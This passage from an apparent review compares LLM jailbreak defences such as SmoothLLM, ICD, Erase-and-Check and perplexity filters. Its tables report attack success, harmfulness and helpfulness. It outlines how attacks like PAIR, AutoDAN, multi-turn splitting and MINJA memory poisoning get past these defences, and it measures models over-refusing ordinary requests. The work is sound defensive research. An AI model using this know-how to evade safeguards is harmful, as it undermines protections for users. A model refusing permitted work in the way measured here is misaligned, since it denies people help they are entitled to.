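SmoothLLM lowered AutoDAN's success rate by 19 to 28 points on all three models, so it has some effect on readable jailbreaks. This may be because AutoDAN, like GCG, optimises its wording against a particular model, and that wording may stop working when SmoothLLM alters it. AutoDAN still succeeded about half the time or more. SmoothLLM's effect on PAIR was smaller.

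ICD was less predictable. It cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral by 28 percentage points but did not change it on Qwen2.5, and AutoDAN succeeded slightly more often against Mistral with ICD than without it. Averaged over all seven attacks, the success rate on Qwen2.5 was 69% without a defence, 66% with ICD and 56% with SmoothLLM. On Mistral, the figures were 88%, 81% and 74%.

ICD worked much better against plain harmful requests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Mistral answered 56% of AdvBench's requests without a defence and none with ICD. On HEx-PHI, another list of harmful requests, ICD cut the rate from 56% to 2%. So refusal examples can make a weakly trained model refuse openly harmful requests, but they do much less once an attacker has disguised the request. This fits Wei and colleagues' theorem, which covers only plain requests. However, Zhang and colleagues found that ICD made Mistral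 less safe on XSTest's plain unsafe prompts.

### How harmful the answers were

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the harmfulness of some of the Qwen2.5 answers from 1 to 5. To save money, they graded only a subset of the results from three attacks: AutoDAN-Turbo; DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it; and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another task.

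| Attack | Measure | No defence | ICD | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | mean harmfulness | 4.61 | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | ASR | 73.3% | 59.0% | 62.7% |
| DRA | mean harmfulness | 4.89 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| DRA | ASR | 94.4% | 95.6% | 69.8% |
| ReNeLLM | mean harmfulness | 4.74 | 4.44 | 4.10 |
| ReNeLLM | ASR | 79.6% | 82.9% | 57.7% |

In-context refusal examples (ICD) and SmoothLLM both lowered the mean harmfulness score for every attack, but the answers remained very harmful. Averaged over the three attacks, the score fell from 4.75 to 4.35 with ICD and to 4.08 with SmoothLLM. Zhao and colleagues' method, which tests the answer for harmfulness while the model is still writing it, lowered the scores to between 1.26 and 1.82.

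When no defence was used, Llama Guard counted 26.7% of the AutoDAN-Turbo answers as safe. If GPT-4.1 had given all of those a 1 and all the others a 5, its mean score would have been 3.93, but it was 4.61. Unless the graded subset was unusual, GPT-4.1 gave high harm scores to many answers that Llama Guard had counted as safe. SmoothLLM's ASRs of 58% to 70% may therefore make it look more protective than it was.

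### A hundred jailbreaks from the internet

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested whether defences still work when an attack breaks the assumption behind them. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts, which include role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, were not optimised against any of the defences.

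The paper states the assumption behind each defence and predicts what would happen if the jailbreaks violated it. It reports that these predictions were fixed before the results were examined. SmoothLLM should not lower the attack success rate, because changing a few characters doesn't change a story. Erase-and-Check should perform the same however much it deletes, because there is no suffix to remove. A perplexity filter should flag almost nothing.

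They ran six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, with three people checking a subset of its labels. SmoothLLM used ten copies and swapped 10% of the characters. The ASRs were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
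| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.5% |

None of the defences made much difference on average, and the choice of model mattered far more. But four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence, so a protective effect could appear only on Granite and Phi-4. On those two, the defences were nowhere near as effective as SmoothLLM was against GCG on Vicuna.

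The predictions mostly held, though some were easy to satisfy. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds, but this result is nearly true by definition because Pratap and colleagues defined the jailbreaks they studied as fluent text with ordinary perplexity.

Erase-and-Check's average attack success rate was 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as predicted. However, Pratap and colleagues also describe 91 successful jailbreaks in which every shortened version was unsafe. Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, so none of these should have reached the model. Either Pratap and colleagues don't use "unsafe" to mean the filter flagged the text, or their version of the procedure follows a different rule.

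### Whether SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe

Phi-4's attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues attribute the increase to the defence, suggesting that random characters leave a jailbreak's meaning intact but make the text look less like the requests the model learned to refuse. A strongly trained model would still refuse, but a borderline one might not. If they are right, altering more characters should make Phi-4 less safe still, but they tested only one alteration rate.

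Their statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect. They made 30 such comparisons of a model with and without a defence, and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Even among the ten involving Granite or Phi-4, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 28% if the comparisons were independent. On the other hand, the test treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated when they were the same 100 prompts, so comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more informative.

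The perplexity filter, which supposedly flagged nothing, provides another way to test the claim. A filter that flags nothing leaves the model unchanged, so its results should match the undefended ones apart from variation between runs. Yet Phi-4's ASR was 11% with the filter and 24% without it. This 13-point drop is almost as large as the rise with SmoothLLM. The test that gave 0.03 for SmoothLLM gives about 0.02 for the drop, even if we count the filter's results as only 100 prompts.

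Pratap and colleagues also mention a second rule, based on token ratios, that "filtered" 803 of the 3,000 records. If this rule blocked prompts, it could explain Phi-4's drop, but not why Gemma 4, which had refused all 100 prompts without a defence, gave harmful answers in 5% of the filtered runs. DeepSeek-R1's ASR also rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, which shouldn't be able to raise it. Something other than the defences must have differed between the runs, whether it was the models' sampling, the judge or the set-up.

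Pratap and colleagues found that the ASR rose in 11 combinations of model and defence, but five of these involve the perplexity filter or Erase-and-Check, which can only block prompts. This weakens the paper's broader claim that defences sometimes make models less safe.

Still, variation between runs may not fully explain Phi-4's results. The study also tested two other defences that alter the prompt, SemanticSmooth and Self-Denoised Smoothing, which blanks out 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. Phi-4's ASR was higher with all three defences that alter the prompt (38%, 36% and 32%) than in the three conditions that don't (24%, 20% and 11%). Granite's results don't show this pattern, with ASRs of 49%, 28% and 62.5% for altered prompts and 56%, 43% and 52% for the rest.

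Results on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, also suggest that alterations can weaken refusals:

| Model and requests | Answered harmfully, no defence | Answered harmfully, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest (Mia and colleagues) | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, XSTest (Mia and colleagues) | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench (Zhao and colleagues) | 55.6% | 47.9% |

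The three models that already refused nearly every request became slightly less safe, while Mistral, which refused fewer than half, became slightly safer. In Mia and colleagues' study, paraphrase had a similar effect to SmoothLLM. Paraphrase stopped almost every jailbreak but raised the share of plain unsafe prompts that got harmful answers to 6.5% on Llama and 10.4% on Qwen3.5.

SmoothLLM therefore probably leads some well-trained models to answer a few more harmful requests, but the 14-point increase on Phi-4 is too uncertain for us to estimate how many.

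### Conversations and agents

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Pratap and colleagues tried this with four-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, gave harmful answers in 75.7% of the conversations. The average across the six models was 42.1%.

The defence in these conversations was a monitor that reads everything written so far after each turn and can stop the exchange. It raised an alarm in 12% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of the 3,474 that didn't. Some alarms in the second group may have been correct responses to failed attacks, but the monitor still missed 88% of the successful attacks, which is a poor result. The original design doesn't specify how to add up suspicion over several turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose a rule, and a different one might work better.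 They didn't test SmoothLLM or Erase-and-Check on these conversations.

Agents can do harm before they write a final answer. Mia and colleagues tested defences for agents against three attacks, using harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, MINJA plants malicious text in the agent's memory, and TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps to influence the agent's planning. The defences included Self-Eval, in which a model checks its own answer for harm, but not SmoothLLM.

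| Attack | Measure | No defence | ICD | Erase-and-Check | Self-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | harmful final answers | 25.0% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 0% |
| AgenticRed | unsafe plans | 35.1% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| MINJA | harmful final answers | 17.3% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0% |
| MINJA | unsafe memory | 93.2% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 95.7% |
| TRACE | harmful final answers | 11.5% | 15.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
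| TRACE | unsafe plans | 91.5% | 93.3% | 89.6% | 93.6% |

Self-Eval stopped every harmful final answer but left the plans and memory about as unsafe as before. Without a defence, the share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91.5% under TRACE. Someone who looked only at final answers would still think the attack had failed, because the agent gave harmful answers to 13.5% of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. MINJA's planted text can do damage later, because the agent retrieved it in every condition that Mia and colleagues tested.

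The percentages imply only 52 tasks, so the smaller differences mean little. Under TRACE, the apparent increase with ICD is from six harmful answers to eight. AgenticRed's effect on planning may not be real either. If each task produced at most one plan, the share of unsafe plans rose from 26% (13 of 50) to 35.1% (13 of 37) only because there were fewer plans in total.

The measure of unsafe tool use is even harder to interpret. Mia and colleagues classed 75% of the undefended agent's task-related tool interactions as unsafe before any attack, and AgenticRed lowered this to 60.6%. The tasks themselves were harmful, so even an ordinary search about one may have counted as unsafe.

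The defences may also have had little chance to protect the earlier steps. In the study's standard set-up, Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools and Llama wrote the answer, so refusal examples shown only to Llama would not affect the choice of tools. An operator could put a defence around each model and check text before it enters the memory, but these tests did not measure how well that would work.

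## What each defence costs in helpfulness and win rate

Most systems receive far more harmless prompts than jailbreaks, so when a defence makes responses less helpful, it mainly affects people who were not attacking the system. Few comparisons measure both this loss of helpfulness and the protection gained. *SelfDefend* (2024), for example, uses ICD, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM as baselines but scores them by attack success rate (ASR). Ji and colleagues compared Erase-and-Check, ICD and SmoothLLM and reported AlpacaEval win rates as well as ASRs.

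### Win rates on three older models

Ji and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests, with jailbreaks written against the undefended models. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared answers to 200 AlpacaEval instructions with those of text-davinci-003, the weak reference from the first version of the test. They also used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lower-case letters. The SmoothLLM figures below are for swaps:

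| Model | Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | IFEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | ICD | 8% | 24% | 48% | 38.4% | 79.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | SmoothLLM | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 92% | 86% | 76% | 44.7% | 90.4% |
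| Llama 2 7B | Erase-and-Check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | ICD | 4% | 2% | 8% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | SmoothLLM | 0% | 36% | 10% | 14.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | | 92% | 58% | 60.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Erase-and-Check | | 12% | 0% | 48.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | ICD | | 30% | 0% | 56.9% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM | | 60% | 8% | 38.3% | 77.6% |

On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, ICD lowered the win rate by far the least, by 7.6 and 1.5 points, compared with 28.2 and 15.1 for SmoothLLM. ICD also stopped more of the PAIR and AutoDAN prompts than SmoothLLM. With 200 instructions, a win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so ICD's loss on GPT-3.5 could be due to chance, but SmoothLLM's losses could not.

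Of the defences, ICD lowered Llama 2's win rate by far the most, from 90.4% to 16.2%. The most likely explanation is that the model refused most of the instructions. If a refusal always loses and the other answers keep their quality, Llama 2 must have refused about 82% of AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. It was already over-cautious, fully refusing 38% of XSTest's safe prompts in Röttger and colleagues' tests. Its low ASRs with ICD are therefore poor evidence that the examples helped it tell attacks from ordinary requests.

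These figures come from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version Ji and colleagues published in December 2025, the attack PromptRS replaces AutoDAN, and PIQA replaces IFEval.

### Helpfulness on two recent models

Mia and colleagues measured the same three defences on XSTest in September 2026, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They didn't report a win rate.

| Measure and model | Undefended | ICD | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
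|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Qwen3.5-4B | 66.5% | 62.2% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 67.5% | 55.8% | 46.6% |
| Combined utility, Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4% | 72.9% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| Combined utility, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0% | 76.5% | 66.6% | 56.3% |
| Over-refusal, Qwen3.5-4B | 2.4% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

ICD again lowered performance only slightly, with no measurable drop on Llama. SmoothLLM performed worse than no defence in every row. It also made both models answer more of XSTest's plainly harmful prompts, so any argument for using it on these models must depend on how it handles disguised requests.

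XSTest is a harsher test of over-refusal than ordinary traffic, so a model that refuses 46.8% of XSTest's safe prompts might refuse very few everyday requests, such as those for recipes.

The helpfulness score can also miss refusals. Self-Reminder, the one-sentence safety instruction, raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 8% to 22%, yet the model's helpfulness score rose from 65.2% to 66.5%. The over-refusal rate includes partial refusals, and the judge may have rated some of those as useful answers.

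### False alarms

An input check doesn't change the prompts it passes, so it reduces helpfulness only by blocking harmless prompts. Its false-positive rate can therefore be estimated from Ji and colleagues' win rates. If every blocked instruction lost and every other answer stayed the same, Erase-and-Check must have blocked about 28% of the AlpacaEval instructions on Vicuna, 38% on Llama 2 and 12% on GPT-3.5. Kumar and colleagues had reported rates of only 2% or 3%, but on short, easy prompts. Ji and colleagues also blame false positives for the method's poor scores on ordinary tasks.

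In Mia and colleagues' results, over-refusal with Erase-and-Check was 2.8% for Qwen and 46.8% for Llama on the same XSTest prompts. The defence added 0.4 points to Qwen's rate and 38.8 to Llama's. A single filter would have flagged much the same prompts for both models, so most likely each model acted as its own filter, and Llama was much readier than Qwen to call a shortened prompt harmful. If so, an operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate again for every new model, even though Erase-and-Check is supposed to work with any of them.

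Llama's extra refusals prevented few harmful answers on plain requests. It refused about 97 more of the 250 safe prompts, while harmful answers to the 200 unsafe ones fell from about five to none.

The Prompt Guard classifier stopped every jailbreak, but it also refused every safe prompt on both models. Mia and colleagues present it as an example of a highly restrictive defence, but a faulty set-up seems more likely, because a check that blocks everything isn't separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. A threshold set far too low or misread labels would have this effect.

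The timings are also odd. Blocking a prompt should save the time needed to answer it, but the final-answer stage took 62.0 seconds with Prompt Guard and 63.4 without it on Qwen, and 4.5 seconds with it and 4.3 without it on Llama. The model may have been writing answers that the system then discarded. We can conclude very little about Prompt Guard from this result until someone repeats the test with a documented threshold.

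Perplexity filters can look free or very expensive, depending on the test. Lin and colleagues measured IFEval accuracy on four models:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7% | 36.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Erase-and-Check | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |

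The filter lowered scores by less than one point in every case. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a perplexity check left accuracy unchanged on school maths and on multiple-choice questions about health, law and mathematics. But with the check in place, all six models fully refused 43% to 45% of 1,000 ordinary questions from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, compared with between 1.6% and 2.8% without a defence.

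Benchmark questions are mostly tidy English prose, which a perplexity filter seldom flags. Real users type fragments, code and other languages, and Alon and Kamfonas found that all of these produce high perplexities. The refusal rate also barely changed from model to model, as expected of a filter that reads only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend perplexity checks as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because the checks reduce accuracy and speed only slightly. Their own refusal figures are a strong reason to choose a threshold on real traffic before following that advice.

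Neither group reports a win rate for the filter, but we can estimate it roughly. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter wrongly flagged about 7% of AlpacaEval's instructions. If Vicuna lost on all of those, its win rate would fall from 86.9% to about 81%.

### A pull towards refusal

ICD doesn't change the user's words or block any prompts. It could make answers worse by, for instance, distracting the model, but the XSTest results suggest that extra refusals account for nearly all of the drop in helpfulness.

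Without a defence, Qwen scored 66.5% on helpfulness and refused 2.4% of the safe prompts. With ICD, refusals rose to 7.6% and helpfulness fell to 62.2%. If refusals score zero and the remaining answers keep their average quality, the extra refusals alone would lower helpfulness to about 63.0%. On Llama, ICD didn't increase refusals and helpfulness didn't fall.

Zhang and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern. ICD raised full refusals of Open Assistant questions by 0.4 to 2.7 points across the five models with a reported figure. It changed accuracy on school maths by less than two points on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.

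The one large exception was Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro's health questions, which fell from 53% to 36% with ICD. Its accuracy on law didn't change, and the other two models were unaffected on health. Refusal examples might make a model more likely to refuse medical questions, which can resemble requests for dangerous advice, but Zhang and colleagues don't break the errors down into refusals and wrong answers. An operator of a medical service should check for this drop in accuracy before using ICD.

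The effect is small on most models and very large on a few. Llama 2 is the extreme case, and it tended strongly to refuse even without refusal examples. If a model is already close to refusing an ordinary question, a few such examples may be enough to make it refuse.

### Damaged text

SmoothLLM reduces helpfulness in a different way, because even the harmless prompts it accepts reach the model with errors in them. More frequent refusals account for only a small part of the loss. If refusals were the only problem, the same calculation predicts helpfulness scores of about 61% for Qwen and 64% for Llama, but the measured scores were 46.1% and 55.8%. The rest of the loss must come from worse answers. Qwen's answers mostly stayed on topic, with relevancy falling from 95.5% to 89.2%, but the judge's rating of their quality fell from 67.3% to 45.5%.

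SmoothLLM reduces accuracy most on tasks that depend on exact details. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 81% to 55% on Llama 3.1, from 55% to 44% on Mistral and from 80% to 72% on Qwen2. If SmoothLLM changes "12 apples" to "72 apples", the model may solve the altered problem correctly but get the original one wrong. A misspelled word is easier to work out from context than a changed number, which may be why accuracy on multiple-choice law questions didn't change.

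Exact instructions are vulnerable for the same reason. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the prompt asks for a letter written entirely in lower case. After they altered a few words of the prompt, Vicuna used ordinary capitals and failed the test. When they repaired the altered prompt before giving it to the model, Vicuna wrote the letter in lower case.

Robey uses results on PIQA, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen to argue that SmoothLLM doesn't impose significant trade-offs. That claim was already doubtful because swaps lowered Llama 2's PIQA score so much, and these later results make it even harder to defend.

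Hase and colleagues also measured the win rate, using a tougher comparison against ready-made answers from Vicuna-13B itself. GPT-4o judged the answers, with a correction for length. Undefended Vicuna won 61.5% of the time. A model facing its own answers should win about 50% of the time, so the ready-made set may come from an earlier version. With SmoothLLM, which swapped 10% of the characters in ten copies of each prompt, the win rate was 27.8%.

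Vicuna therefore kept about 45% of its wins in this test, compared with 68% in Ji and colleagues' test. A damaged prompt often leads to a mediocre answer, which can still beat text-davinci-003 but will usually lose to a competent answer from Vicuna.

Hase and colleagues' defence, RESTA, adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than changing its characters. At its mildest reported setting, the win rate was 60.5%, only one point below the undefended model, and PAIR succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 65.8% against SmoothLLM. They also tried a hybrid that alters characters as SmoothLLM does but generates everything after the first 20 tokens of the response from the original prompt. Its win rate was about 46% to 48% at the settings they used against GCG and PAIR. Returning to the original prompt seems to recover a good part of the win rate lost with SmoothLLM,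 though the amount of alteration may also have differed.

SmoothLLM's character swaps lower the win rate more than the vote does. When SemanticSmooth, Ji and colleagues' voting defence, only corrected the spelling in each copy, Vicuna had a win rate of 81.9%, compared with 58.7% for swaps. Protection against readable jailbreaks was about the same. PAIR succeeded 52% of the time against spelling correction and 46% against swaps, while AutoDAN succeeded 50% and 56% of the time. On GPT-3.5 the two methods were also nearly level against both attacks, but the win rate was 89.2% with spelling correction and 77.6% with swaps. Swaps did much better on Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded 36% of the time against them and 60% against spelling correction. The heavier damage to the text therefore helped against GCG's suffixes on Vicuna and against PAIR and AutoDAN on Llama 2. In the other cases it added little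 or no protection and still made ordinary answers worse.

The version with a trained policy kept Vicuna's win rate at 84.4% and its IFEval score at 44.2%. The IFEval score may be inflated because the policy's harmless training prompts also came from IFEval, though testing used different ones.

### Time and computing costs

Mia and colleagues recorded the average time from a user's question to the agent's final answer, including the time spent choosing tools:

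| Model | Undefended | ICD | Erase-and-Check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.4 s | 79.3 s | 86.3 s | 824.8 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 s | 13.3 s | 19.2 s | 59.3 s |

With SmoothLLM, a Qwen user would wait nearly 14 minutes. The slowdown looks smaller on Llama only because choosing tools takes about nine seconds with or without a defence. SmoothLLM made the final-answer stage alone take 12 to 13 times as long on both models, roughly what running ten copies one after another would need. Robey and colleagues' much shorter delays show that running the copies in parallel can avoid most of the wait, but the operator still pays for the computing power they use.

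The token counts in the same study understate how much computation SmoothLLM uses. Mia and colleagues report about 2,940 tokens per prompt for SmoothLLM on Qwen and 2,290 without a defence, an increase of 29%. Writing several complete answers must use several times as many tokens, so the counts probably include only the answer that the system returned. Zhang and colleagues measured latency and energy directly and found that SmoothLLM increased both by more than 400% on Llama 3.1.

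*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM works better when Llama Guard, rather than a phrase list, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. But this adds to the compute SmoothLLM needs, because the operator has to run a second model, and each prompt needs about ten forward passes.

ICD's examples added about 200 tokens to each prompt on Llama, with no visible effect on waiting time. On short questions, they raised the total from 298 tokens to 506, which a customer who pays by the token would notice.

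### Whether the protection is worth the price

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks arrive. In a hypothetical stream of 10,000 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, 10 are jailbreaks like those Mia and colleagues used and 100 are harmless but alarming, like XSTest's safe prompts. Based on their figures, each defence would stop one or two jailbreaks that the model would otherwise have answered. Erase-and-Check would also refuse about 39 more of the alarming prompts than the undefended model, while ICD would refuse slightly fewer. SmoothLLM would refuse only two more, but it would damage all 9,990 harmless prompts.

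The number of refusals worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer depends on the subject. It could be many for biological weapons but very few for mild rudeness, and no benchmark can settle it. But when two defences stop about the same number of attacks, an operator has no reason to choose the one that reduces helpfulness more. On this model, ICD and SmoothLLM had almost the same average ASR, and only SmoothLLM reduced helpfulness. SmoothLLM might still be preferable for someone mainly worried about AutoDAN, which it stopped more often.

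SmoothLLM also does poorly on Qwen2.5. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it lowered PAIR's success rate only from 32% to 24% and halved IFEval accuracy. Erase-and-Check reduced accuracy slightly less and gave much more protection, lowering PAIR's success rate to 6%.

ICD's advantage shrinks when the attacker works against the defended model. In Ji and colleagues' tests of this on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 76% of the time with no defence, 58% against ICD and 48% against SmoothLLM with swaps. For AutoDAN the rates were 90%, 86% and 56%, so ICD gave almost no protection against it. SmoothLLM lowers response quality more than ICD does, but it protected the model better against both attacks. Erase-and-Check did better than SmoothLLM against PAIR, at 28%, and slightly worse against AutoDAN, at 60%. The undefended rates in the earlier table were both 100%, which suggests that the two experiments counted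 attempts differently, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment.

### The defences on all three scores

The table below gives the harmfulness, helpfulness and win-rate results. It also includes ASR because no graded harmfulness score is available for Erase-and-Check. All cells in a row come from one source, and blanks mark missing results. No model has results for harmfulness, helpfulness and win rate together, so a defence's rank in one row can't be assumed to hold in another. SmoothLLM's win rates are for swap perturbations.

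| Score and model | Undefended | Input check (Erase-and-Check) | ICD | SmoothLLM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmfulness (1–5), three attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.75 | | 4.35 | 4.08 | Zhao and colleagues |
| ASR, nine attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 21.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | Mia and colleagues |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3.5-4B | 66.5% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 46.1% | Mia and colleagues |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 46.6% | 67.5% | 55.8% | Mia and colleagues |
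| Win rate against text-davinci-003, Vicuna-13B | 86.9% | 62.8% | 79.3% | 58.7% | Ji and colleagues |
| Win rate against text-davinci-003, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 56.4% | 16.2% | 67.9% | Ji and colleagues |
| Win rate against text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 81.8% | 91.2% | 77.6% | Ji and colleagues |
| Length-controlled win rate against Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-13B | 61.5% | | | 27.8% | Hase and colleagues |

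## Why published comparisons disagree

When PAIR is run directly against Vicuna defended by SmoothLLM, it succeeds 48% of the time in Ji and colleagues' tests and 60% of the time in Lin and colleagues'. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports 98%, six percentage points more than PAIR achieved against their undefended model. The three papers may differ in SmoothLLM's settings, the judge and the strength of the attack.

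### Settings

Wang and colleagues compared their own defence, backtranslation, with SmoothLLM. In backtranslation, a language model guesses the original request from the protected model's answer, and the system refuses if the protected model refuses the guessed request. They ran SmoothLLM with three copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters.

Using three copies of each prompt instead of ten weakens SmoothLLM against some attacks but not others. In these tests, it stopped 92% of GCG attempts on Vicuna. If every GCG prompt were equally likely to fail when perturbed, ten copies would raise that to over 99%. SmoothLLM stopped only 24% of AutoDAN attempts, and under the same assumption ten copies would lower that to about 18%, because voting over more copies makes the likelier outcome more certain. Using three copies also made SmoothLLM look faster. It took 128 seconds per ordinary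 prompt, about three times as long as the undefended model, whereas ten copies run one after another would take roughly ten times as long as that model.

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) introduces a defence of the same name, a classifier that uses the protected model's internal activations. Its version of SmoothLLM uses ten copies but a different vote, treating a prompt as harmful if the model refuses most of the copies. If this version then answers accepted prompts in their original form, instead of returning an answer to a damaged copy, its helpfulness scores should be higher.

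The two rules can also treat ties differently. When five copies out of ten get a refusal, the original rule returns a refusal, but a rule that requires refusals on more than half the copies lets the prompt through. If a jailbreak has a 50% chance of failing on each altered copy, the chance of a safe outcome is 62% under the original rule and 38% under the other.

The choice of helpfulness test matters just as much. Goren and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions and found that SmoothLLM added none on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma 3 12B. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, where SmoothLLM lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.71 to 7.35 and Llama 2's from 7.36 to 5.81. Counting refusals doesn't detect bad answers, so SmoothLLM appears to reduce helpfulness only in Wang and colleagues' paper.

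The number of refusal examples in ICD also varies. ICD's inventors used one or two, Wang and colleagues used one, and Luo and Han (2026) used ten in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*.

Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to Vicuna-7B. The attack success rate was about 33% for single attempts, but 98% when they repeated each request 80 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The number of attempts may help explain why GCG never succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Mia and colleagues' tests but reached 40% in Luo and Han's, which allowed 15 attempts per request. Plain requests reached 22% with the same number of attempts.

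### Judges

Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases is less accurate for SmoothLLM than for ICD. A typical ICD refusal contains a stock apology that is on the list, but SmoothLLM's confused replies to garbled text contain no listed phrase and are counted as jailbreaks, as Robey and colleagues noted.

Language models are better judges, but they can also overcount. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, ran five attacks on four models with 200 AdvBench requests. Five graduate students judged the answers, with a majority vote where they disagreed. Averaging the published rates over the 20 combinations of attack and model gives the following:

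| Judge | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| People | 11.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.0% |
| Judge from the PAIR paper | 14.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| HarmBench | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 with a widely used prompt | 38.6% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% |
| Refusal phrases | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues write that the GPT-4 judge overestimates the ASR "by an average of 27%". This must mean percentage points, since the ASR was 38.6% by GPT-4's labels and 11.1% by human labels, which is about three and a half times as many successes.

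Part of the gap comes from a strict definition of success. The students sorted answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. A vague description of how to build a bomb counts as a failed jailbreak under this scheme, although many operators would consider it a failure of the model's safety training. Liu and colleagues were also promoting their own judge, which uses the same categories and averaged 9.7%.

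The results also probably contain a copying error. For PAIR, six of the automated judges have exactly the same rate on Vicuna as on GPT-4o-mini, while the human rates differ. Leaving out either model's PAIR result still gives a gap of about 27 points.

The GPT-4 judge overcounts some attacks' successes more than others', so it also ranks the attacks incorrectly. On GPT-3.5, people found CodeChameleon the least successful of the five attacks, at 6.5%, while the judge put it second highest, at 50%. Liu and colleagues didn't test defences, but the same problem could affect comparisons of them. If SmoothLLM's damaged prompts lead to vague or irrelevant answers more often than ICD does, this judge would understate SmoothLLM's protection more than ICD's.

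The score at which an answer counts as a jailbreak also affects the results. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 rates harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, so an answer rated 9 counts as a successful defence. For PAP, an attack that rewrites requests persuasively, they used a scale of 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as a jailbreak, although PAP's inventors had required a 5. Their main results table contains both kinds of score.

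Luo and Han compared four judges with human labels. They took 50 answers from each of ten experiments, half of which the automated judges had mostly labelled as jailbreaks, and labelled all 500 themselves. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance:

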